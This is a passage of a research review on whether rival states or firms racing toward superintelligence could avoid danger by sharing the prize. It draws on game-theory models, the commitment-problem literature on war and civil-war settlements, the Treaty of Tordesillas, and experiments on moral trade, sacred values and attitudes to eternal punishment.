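*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing does make both sides safer in this model. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W is the same as enmity and r is 1 − W.

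The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause.

| Rival-win value r | If the rival pauses too | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.0 |

A larger r makes a joint pause much easier to keep. At r = 0.7, neither state would break it even if a catastrophe were no worse than getting nothing. But between the two thresholds, a joint race is also stable. Although sharing the prize can make both states willing to pause, it gives neither a reason to trust the other, and each will race if it expects the other to.

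*Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and each firm slows down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. The model has no final prize to share, but it is relevant to how the parties could monitor a deal. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use information to detect cheating and respond to it.

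Rivals could also share knowledge before either reaches AGI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing because a side that cheats loses the benefits. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

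### From the models to a real race

Sharing resources may not reassure a state that fears for its survival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can come from old hostility or from the danger posed by a rival's new technology. A share of the galaxies does not remove that danger if the winner could still disarm or conquer the loser. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. To raise r for such a state, a deal would have to protect its security as well as give it resources.

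These models also omit some of a frightened state's options. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a country that expected to lose might attack before its rival finished. He also doubts that AI will soon give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, noting that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful. If he is right, r may be fairly high even without a deal, because the loser would keep its independence. But the two sides could then enter a standoff like the Cold War, and these models can't show how dangerous that would be because they stop when somebody wins.

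Sharing also doesn't remove the incentive to hurry if each side's share depends on its speed. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide a fixed benefit in proportion to how fast they develop AI. Two equally fast teams get half each, but a team that goes 10 per cent faster gets 52.4 per cent. The Nash bargaining solution creates a similar incentive. In the earlier example of a race with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, each extra percentage point of winning probability adds 0.8 points to a side's share. Rivals who expect to bargain later may therefore race to improve their position. Fixing the shares in advance would remove that motive.

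Sharing the prize also reduces risk less when teams doubt each other's promises. Suppose two teams promise each other terms that would make r equal to 0.9, but each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will keep its promise, and expects nothing otherwise. The effective r is then 0.45. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities and μ = 1, this doubt raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 45 per cent, slightly above the risk when both teams fully trust a promise that sets r at only 0.5.

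In all the models with a prize, narrowing the gap between winning and losing reduces danger. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the models all assume that rivals take risks in order to win, so a smaller reward for winning almost has to make them more careful. The models are useful for finding out which further assumptions matter, such as whether waiting makes anyone safer.

Their numbers are much less reliable. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the influence of speed so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Removing the contest closes over 90 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule at that risk, but only 69 per cent if the initial risk is 25 per cent. If the companies first take full account of the danger their own research creates, removing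 the contest closes only about 39 per cent of the original gap.

Experiments can test how people behave in such games, but the games may leave out the danger that matters most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI models in a simple race where unsafe development is faster. Only the winner risks a setback, so the game can't show how players would respond to the risk of a catastrophe they would all share.

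Evidence about how much speed developers gain by cutting safety would be more useful. In Armstrong's model, when neither of two teams has promised the other anything (r = 0) and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the risk is 50 per cent at μ = 1 but zero at μ = 2.

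## The commitment problem and the historical record of power-sharing pacts

A promise to share the prize makes a race safer only if the rivals believe it. Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in wars, where two sides often fight although both would prefer a deal. When a deal fails because a party can't bind itself to keep it later, they call this a commitment problem. Most of the evidence about real pacts comes from civil wars and dictatorships, where no court or police force can enforce a pact.

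### Why rational states fight

War harms both sides, so two states that want the same thing should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows this with a simple model. Suppose states A and B both want something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would do c₁ of damage to A and c₂ to B. A prefers any share larger than p − c₁ to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is smaller than p + c₂. If the odds are even and war does 0.1 of damage to each side, both prefer peace whenever A gets between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon offers three explanations for why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a share in that range.

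One obstacle to a power-sharing deal is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed account of Japan's plans would have helped them defeat those plans. Rivals close to AGI would have the same problem. A company or state could exaggerate its lead to get better terms, and if it proved the lead by revealing its methods, its rival might catch up.

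Commitment problems are another explanation for war. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1, that each loses 0.1 by fighting, and that whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each state can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so neither will accept a smaller share in peace, and two shares of that size add up to more than 1. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Even European leaders in July 1914, who held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, didn't reason this way. But if superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, as Aschenbrenner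 expects, the advantage of striking first would be larger than any those leaders had in mind.

Fearon's remaining explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that some goods may be indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Even then, one side could pay the other, or they could take turns. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. Suppose only one of two states can have a territory, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and war would destroy a tenth of its value. Fighting is worth 45% of the territory's original value to each state and a coin toss is worth 50%, so both should prefer the toss. They fight only because the loser of the toss might refuse to accept the result. A lottery held in place of an AGI race would have the same weakness, and people who think it wrong to gamble with certain values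 might refuse to take part even if the result could be enforced.

More information doesn't always bring peace. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Openness could likewise make conflict more likely in an AGI race if one side learned that the other intended to dominate it.

### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other and neither enjoys fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and only the final division counts. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4. If it waits, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9. A could then expect 0.8 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, so B could hope for at most 0.2. If A could dictate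 the terms, B would get nothing, because B would expect to gain nothing from a war at those odds. Both outcomes are worse for B than 0.4, so it fights now.

An even split would be better for both, since A also nets only 0.4 from a war today. A would gladly promise to split evenly. But B knows that A will later be able to get 0.8 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe the promise unless something binds A to it.

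A can credibly promise to leave B at most A's later chance of losing plus A's later cost of fighting. In the table, B nets 0.4 by fighting now.

| A's later chance of winning | A's later cost of fighting | Most that A can credibly leave B | Must B prefer to fight now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

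If the cost of war stays the same, B prefers to fight whenever A's chance of winning will rise by more than the combined cost of the war, which is 0.2 here. Powell shows more generally that parties dividing a stream of benefits over time will fight if power shifts between consecutive periods by more than they would save by avoiding war. A stream of benefits makes peace easier because A can give B a large share while A is still weak, so only a large and rapid shift causes war. Such early concessions would do little for two parties with linear preferences in an AGI race, since nearly all the resources they care about are still out of reach.

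Fearon stresses that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. German leaders worried in 1914 that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war on its own.

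A rising state may therefore gain by giving up some of its future strength. If A could cap its later chance of winning at 0.7, it could credibly leave B 0.4 and keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 it would net from a war today. European powers sometimes did something similar when one gained territory and let the others take compensation. The leader in an AGI race could share chips or trained models, but this would put dangerous systems in more hands.

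Concessions can also make a commitment problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon believes both wanted to avoid. A country that hands over its most advanced chips in return for a promised share of the future runs the same risk that the recipient will use the concession to press for more.

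### A laggard whose rival is close to superintelligence

In most conflicts, the cost of war helps to keep the peace. If war cost each side 0.4, B would net only 0.1 by fighting now, and A could credibly promise B up to 0.5 even after A's chance of winning rose to 0.9. But if A will soon have a decisive strategic advantage that lets it win for certain and at no cost, it cannot credibly promise B anything, and B should fight now even to net 0.1. B would then be deterred only if it expected war to cost it more than it could win, as a nuclear war might.

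A laggard could fight without invading, by bombing or sabotaging its rival's data centres or by abandoning safety precautions to catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory here and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

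A laggard with modest wants has much less reason to fight. In the original example, A can credibly leave B up to 0.2, so if 1 per cent of the resources would satisfy B, it could safely wait if A offered it that much. If B's utility is linear in resources and B places no value on what A does with the rest, the rival-win value r is at most 0.2, however large a share the treaty gives B.

### Civil wars and outside guarantees

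Civil wars are a good test of the theory because a settlement usually requires both sides to give up their separate armies. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She found that 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. She argues that states can keep their armies after they make peace, while the parties to a civil war have to disarm when no neutral police force exists to protect them, and whoever disarms first may not survive a betrayal.

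Foreign countries can help by guaranteeing the parties' safety while they disarm. For Walter, a guarantee could be a public promise to intervene, a force of at least 500 soldiers or a force of at least 10,000. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years.

| Type of war | Number of wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations but no guarantee | 11 | 2 |
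| No negotiations and no guarantee | 24 | 0 |

The correlation between guarantees and settlement was 0.84 across all the wars and 0.78 among the 17 with negotiations. Walter argues that the two settlements without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support her theory. The parties there had no organised armies of their own, so neither could launch a surprise attack.

Wars over easily divided stakes were not much more likely to end in a settlement. Walter classed ten wars as easy to settle by partition, because the two sides lived in separate regions with similar resources. Two of those ten ended in a settlement, compared with four of the 23 wars in which partition was impossible. The philosophical case for moral trade depends heavily on how well the parties can divide what they want, but in these wars divisibility made little difference unless the two sides could also trust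 each other.

In her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter found that 62 per cent of civil-war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 led to a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of them. They often agreed on land reform or majority rule and then went back to war because neither side dared to disarm.

The negotiators cared a great deal about who would control the soldiers. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and let Ian Smith's white government have every seat in parliament than the reverse. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. The settlement also gave rebels and white settlers a way to escape if they were attacked, which a country that lost an AGI race might not have. It placed many of the rebels' assembly points near the borders with Mozambique and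 Zambia, and it let the settlers keep British citizenship.

Walter's result is less secure than it looks. If her six successes in six attempts were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as about 54 per cent, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Her definitions also favour the theory. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee only if they brought peace, which makes the two Lebanese cases partly circular. In Chad, three African countries promised peacekeepers who failed to arrive on time. She counted that war as having no guarantee, although a public promise alone was enough in Sudan, so the perfect record partly reflects which guarantors kept their word.

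Foreign governments may also choose to guarantee the settlements that were most likely to succeed anyway. Walter tried to rule this out by looking only at wars with negotiations and by reading the history of each settlement. In Uganda in 1985, for example, the parties had settled their political and military disputes, but Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force and the parties never carried out the agreement. Twenty years after Walter's article, Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) reported that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a settlement needs a forceful guarantee. Nicaragua's guarantee, for example, consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers.

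Five years is also short compared with the future that rivals for AGI would be dividing. Sudan's 1972 settlement gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. It counts as a success in Walter's data, but President Nimeiry dissolved the southern government in 1983 and the civil war resumed.

An outside guarantor needs an interest in keeping its promise and enough force to punish whoever breaks the deal. No country could play that role for the United States and China today, and none could even in principle if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

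### Which kinds of power-sharing last

Some settlements give the parties ways to protect themselves after the peacekeepers leave. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. The more kinds of power a settlement shared (political, territorial, military and economic), the more likely peace was to last. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) looked at 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out these terms in full. But parties who already trust each other are probably more willing to merge their armies, so the studies may overstate how much the terms themselves achieved.

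Temporary power-sharing may be worse than none. Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. She counted a conflict as over if the fighting stopped within six months and stayed stopped for at least five years. Her model gives an otherwise average conflict a 58 per cent chance of ending if the settlement includes no power-sharing, 22 per cent if the parties share power only during a transition, and 94 per cent if the constitution guarantees the rebels a lasting role.

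Johnson's explanation is close to Fearon's. A government keeps an army after the settlement and usually has the advantage in elections, while the rebels become weaker with every unit they disarm. If the rebels' share of power will expire, their best option is to return to war while they can still fight. In Angola in 1992, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war after seeing the results of the first round of the presidential election, even though the government was keeping to the settlement. Burundi's later settlement gave the Tutsi minority extra seats and required a two-thirds majority for major laws, so the minority kept a veto even if it lost elections.

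Rebel leaders' control over soldiers mattered more than their fighters' places in the national army. In a separate model, merging the rebels into the army without giving their leaders a share of the command had a predicted success rate of 29 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when the leaders did get a share. Peacekeepers had no consistent effect in Johnson's models, which conflicts with Walter's emphasis on outside protection.

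The contrast is even sharper in Johnson's illustrative list of 16 African settlements. All eight with constitutional power-sharing ended the conflict, and none of the eight with only transitional power-sharing did. But one of the successes was Angola's 2002 settlement, which the rebels signed six weeks after government troops killed their leader, Jonas Savimbi. The rebels' defeat probably did more to end that war than the settlement's terms did. Johnson found no clear sign that certain conditions led parties to choose one kind of power-sharing over another, although statistical controls cannot fully replace a randomised experiment. She also notes that violence later returned to Mali and Mozambique, two of the eight successes.

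Researchers disagree about whether power-sharing has any effect of its own. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that how a war ended influenced whether a country adopted power-sharing, and that power-sharing did not prevent renewed conflict. By contrast, *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that sharing executive power among several ethnic groups works much better than its reputation suggests and is, on average, a suitable way to secure peace.

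Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define power sharing. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a ruler who hands out money or offices hasn't shared power unless the arrangement also means that taking them back would hurt the ruler. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to hold the government to the bargain. By this definition, a victor that controlled every weapon and gave the loser a thousand galaxies would be sharing wealth without sharing power.

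Meng and colleagues think that where institutions are weak, a ruler can credibly promise to share power only with people who can defend their share. But those people could also use that ability to overthrow the ruler. A ruler will therefore share power only if the other side could punish a betrayal, would not attack if it got its share, and would leave the ruler with enough to make the deal worthwhile. The winner of an AGI race could make its promise believable by giving the loser a superintelligence of its own, but the loser could then use it against the winner.

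### Pacts among dictators

Dictators rarely control enough soldiers and officials to rule alone, so they have to share power with allies. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent, of the 303 for whom he could establish what happened. Popular uprisings removed only 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

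Svolik argues that dictators and their allies struggle to share power because no independent authority can enforce their agreements and either side may turn to violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat of a coup. While that threat is credible, the dictator has to respect their interests. But a coup may fail, so the allies may hesitate to attempt one when he takes a little more power than they agreed. If he gets away with this several times, he can become too strong for them to remove. Stalin, for example, began as the first among equals and ended with unlimited power over every Soviet official.

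Dictators rarely escape their allies' control, but when they do, the change is hard to reverse. They tend to rule for a long time and to lose power in some way other than removal by those allies. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. The robotic army that Aschenbrenner fears would give a dictator the same freedom from the start.

Regular meetings and formal rules can help a dictator's allies notice early when he is trying to take more than his share. They also prevent coups based on false suspicions. Svolik's example is the Chinese leadership from Jiang Zemin onwards, which governed through committees that met on a fixed schedule. But these rules proved easier to change than they seemed. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023.

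Svolik's figures cover only ousted leaders, so they don't measure how often pacts among dictators fail. A dictator who kept his promises until he died in office isn't among the 303. But a broader count gives a similar impression. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

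### The Treaty of Tordesillas

The closest historical parallel to dividing the galaxies may be the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in June 1494, less than two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. They drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim any lands its sailors found east of the line, and Spain any to the west, though neither knew what was there. When Pedro Álvares Cabral reached Brazil in 1500, the coast turned out to be on Portugal's side.

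A division was easier because Portugal mainly wanted to protect its route around Africa to India, while Spain wanted to follow up Columbus's discoveries. Each was also strong enough at home to make a war expensive for the other.

Spain and Portugal kept to the Treaty of Tordesillas fairly well at first, although they couldn't locate the dividing line. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, and the joint expedition meant to mark the boundary never sailed. The treaty also left open where the line ran on the far side of the world. After Magellan's ships reached the Moluccas, the source of the world's cloves, both countries claimed the islands, and a conference of experts in 1524 failed to settle the matter. In 1529 Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats. Modern measurements put the islands on Portugal's side, so Portugal had paid for islands that the treaty already gave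 it.

Both countries later broke the agreement where this was easy. Spain colonised the Philippines from 1565, although they were on Portugal's side of the line drawn in 1529. Portuguese settlers moved far into the South American interior, which was easier while the two countries shared a king from 1580 to 1640. The agreement had helped to prevent a major war over the new lands in the sixteenth century, but in 1750 the Treaty of Madrid abandoned the old line and recognised most of what each side had occupied.

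Other European powers never accepted the division of the world between Spain and Portugal. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world, and French colonists settled at Rio de Janeiro in 1555. In the seventeenth century the Dutch drove the Portuguese out of the Moluccas and held part of Brazil for 24 years. The people who already lived in the divided lands had no say, and many lost their freedom or their lives.

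A pact between the United States and China would face the same difficulty with any third country that could build AGI. It might last longer than the Treaty of Tordesillas if the two countries could keep all others out of the race, which Spain and Portugal could not do. Keeping them out would protect the pact but harm everyone outside it.

### How far the record applies to AGI

Most of these pacts gave the parties time to react. Savimbi could return to war after he saw the election results, and Portugal could send more ships to the Moluccas. A government that broke a settlement had to expect a new rebellion. An AGI race might change the balance of power within months and leave the loser permanently unable to retaliate. No pact in these studies faced such a change, so even a high success rate among them would be weak evidence that a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would keep its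 word.

The distinction between civil wars and wars between states is also less reassuring when one side could build superintelligence first. A deal between the United States and China should be easier to reach than a civil-war settlement because they would not have to merge their armies. But if only one of them built superintelligence, the other's army could become useless without anyone having disarmed it, leaving that country as exposed as a rebel group that had handed in its weapons.

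The record is much more relevant if the lead never becomes decisive. Walter found that military stalemate was the only factor other than a guarantee that helped predict which negotiations would succeed, with a correlation of 0.49. Two countries that stayed roughly equal throughout AGI development would have a similar reason to keep their promises.

Selection effects distort the record in both directions. The civil-war studies leave out groups that shared power without ever fighting, such as the Dutch and French speakers of Belgium, so they probably make power-sharing look harder than it is. They also contain few cases of a side offering to share power when it was about to win. A government in that position usually fights on until it wins, and 33 of Walter's 41 wars ended in victory for one side. The successful settlements therefore come mainly from the conflicts that least resemble a race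 with a clear leader.

Johnson's results suggest that a pact over AGI would be most likely to break down if it promised the laggard a share after the leader had built superintelligence, because the laggard would have reason to leave as soon as it could see that it was going to lose. The pact would be more stable if it gave both sides lasting control over chips, data centres or the most capable models before that point. An AI that both sides trusted to enforce the pact might take the place of the missing guarantor, but they would need to put it in charge while each could still refuse.

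These studies measure whether the fighting stopped and for how long, so even a perfect record of kept promises would not show how much the losers valued the result. A defeated group that lives in fear and one that is content with its share both count as at peace, although the rival-win value r would be close to zero for the first and might be close to 1 for the second.

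## Experiments and surveys on values people will not trade

Whether a losing side would be content with a share of the future depends on which values its people would trade, and for what. In two experiments in 2024, most Americans accepted a moral trade with a political opponent. But in earlier experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, offers of money made some people angrier about a compromise. A survey in six countries found that a minority wanted other people to suffer forever.

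### Offers to cancel political donations

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, put offers like Ord's gun-control trade to about 4,300 Americans. In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause. Half imagined meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing party's cause. A mutual friend suggested that both instead give their money to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital, which would get $200 while neither party got anything. The other half considered the same offer, but with donations to pro-life and pro-choice organisations.

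Pelc found that 86 per cent would accept the deal over party donations and 73 per cent the deal over abortion. He also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the deal would make the world better. Those with strong views on the issue averaged 6.5, compared with 7.2 for everyone else.

Pelc expected the idea to seem more normal to people who had just read that members of Congress often trade votes, but they were significantly less likely to accept it. The drop occurred among people who judge actions mainly by duties and rules, but not among the few who judge them mainly by results. Pelc suspects that the comparison reminded people of their misgivings about bargaining over principles.

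Pelc then tried to make the offer less attractive. The second experiment ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. A programme to conserve public parks replaced the hospital, and he described the other donor, Alex, as either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party. Even so, 83 per cent of participants accepted the offer.

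| Participant | Accepted when Alex was moderate | Accepted when Alex was strongly committed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate partisan | 89% | 87% |
| Strong partisan | 77% | 79% |

Pelc had predicted people would be more eager to stop a donation by a committed opponent. He thinks this effect may exist but that dislike of such opponents cancelled it out. A simpler explanation is that $100 helps the other party equally whoever gives it, so the donor's convictions shouldn't matter.

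In the second experiment, atheists were significantly more willing to trade than other people, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them. In the first, the gap between atheists and others fell just short of statistical significance. There is weaker evidence that moral reasoning matters. People who judge actions by their results were slightly more willing to trade in the first experiment, at a lenient standard of significance, but no more willing in the second.

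Pelc also asked participants in the first experiment to choose their main worry about the deal.

| Main worry | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor won't keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

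Distrust was the most common single worry in both cases. On abortion, however, more people chose one of the two objections of principle (29 per cent) than chose distrust.

The distrust is reasonable, because both donors have a motive to cheat. Suppose each has $100 to give, and values a dollar for their own party at 1, a dollar for the other party at −1 and a dollar for the parks at 0.5. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each donor gets 0. If both give to the parks, each gets 100. But a donor who secretly gives to their party while the other gives to the parks gets 150 and leaves the other with −50. Donors who care more about politics gain more by cheating, so those with the strongest convictions are the hardest to trust.

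The acceptance rates probably overstate how many real donors would trade, because nobody in either experiment had money at stake. Pelc also didn't ask how many people already preferred the hospital or the parks to a political cause, and those people would give up nothing by accepting. Pelc blames the failure of Repledge, the 2012 website for real donors, on a shortage of money more than on the legal obstacles that Ord describes. The founder estimated the cost of running the site at $2 million, mostly for a system to process credit cards.

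The trade also requires a cause that is unrelated to the dispute. Pelc chose charities for health, animals and conservation because Americans' views on those subjects have little to do with their party. He warns that such causes become harder to find as more issues become partisan. Two governments that saw every issue as part of their rivalry would have the same problem.

Pelc hoped that a completed trade might make opponents more tolerant of each other, but the effect in his January 2025 draft was too small to be statistically significant. The abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, however, suggests that moral trade may reduce polarisation.

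### Why an offer of money can backfire

Pelc asked people to give up a donation, but some conflicts are about sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for money or other material goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied how people react when someone even considers such an exchange. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought badly of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. But if he had to choose between two dying children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

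Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. People who had thought about a taboo trade-off tended to reaffirm the threatened value, for example by offering to help with an organ donation campaign. Pelc thinks his description of vote trading in Congress may have provoked a similar reaction.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) applied the distinction to a real conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*. Their participants were 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal:

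- The basic version required their own side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as the settlers' claim to the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to homes lost in 1948.
- The sweetened version added a material benefit, such as money or a life free of violence.
- The symbolic version added a sacrifice by the other side. Settlers, for example, read that the Palestinians would renounce their own sacred right of return.

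Almost half of the settlers thought it was never permissible to give up the land, whatever the benefit. Among people who held the issue sacred in this way, the sweetened deal provoked more anger and more support for violence than the basic one. The symbolic deal provoked less of both, although it brought them no material benefit. People who didn't hold the issue sacred did not react this way to money.

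*Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports the same reaction among political leaders. Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, rejected a peace deal that didn't include a right of return, and rejected it more angrily when it came with generous American aid for rebuilding. He thought an Israeli apology for 1948 would matter, but only as a beginning, because something also had to be done about the lost houses and land. An apology might therefore make it possible to discuss compensation that would be insulting without one.

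In *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) later found a similar backlash in Iran. A small minority of Iranians treated nuclear energy as sacred, and material incentives to give it up made them angrier and more opposed to a deal. The same wasn't true of nuclear weapons. This supports the earlier result, although Atran and Ginges worked on both studies. Both studies measured what people felt and thought about imaginary deals, so they can't show how many would fight against a real one.

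Pelc's high acceptance rates are compatible with these findings, because his offer resembled the symbolic deal more than the sweetened one. Neither donor received any money, both made the same sacrifice, and neither had to renounce a belief. By contrast, a settler who accepted money for land would have to give up the thing they held sacred.

How an exchange is described and organised can also affect whether people accept it. Tetlock has argued that sacred values are often less rigid than they sound, and that people may accept a forbidden exchange if they can see it as a choice between two sacred values. For example, a government that refuses to put a price on human life still has to set a hospital budget. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) reviews contested markets and concludes that public support depends partly on rules that can separate who gets paid from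 who gets the goods.

The winner of an AGI race could misjudge an offer in the same way. If Chinese leaders held their claim to Taiwan sacred, offering them a larger share of the benefits of superintelligence to give it up might make them less willing to agree. The United States might do better to offer a concession that was painful for Americans too.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Some people want things that nobody else could safely let them have. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay by David Althaus, Clare Harris and others, includes a survey about extreme punishment in six countries. Participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with three statements about creating eternal pain for people who deserve it. They also chose how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, from "not at all" to "forever", and estimated what proportion of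 humanity deserves to suffer it forever.

The strictest measure counts only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this fate. The table gives the range across each group of countries.

| Statement | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
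| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures come from 1,084 of the 3,082 people who took part. The researchers kept only those who passed two attention checks, reported answering honestly and gave a plausible age. They also removed people whose estimates were badly inconsistent, such as someone who thought that 80 per cent of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and 60 per cent deserved unbearable pain forever. They accepted totals of up to 110 per cent to allow for small arithmetic mistakes. Even stricter rules left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less punitive.

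The filtering led to a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared. A reader had used a table that covered 2,980 people, almost everyone who took the survey. Althaus replied that these numbers were worthless because many of the participants had clearly not paid attention, and promised to label the table properly. He wrote that 25 per cent of the Chinese respondents who passed the filters thought that at least a tenth of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

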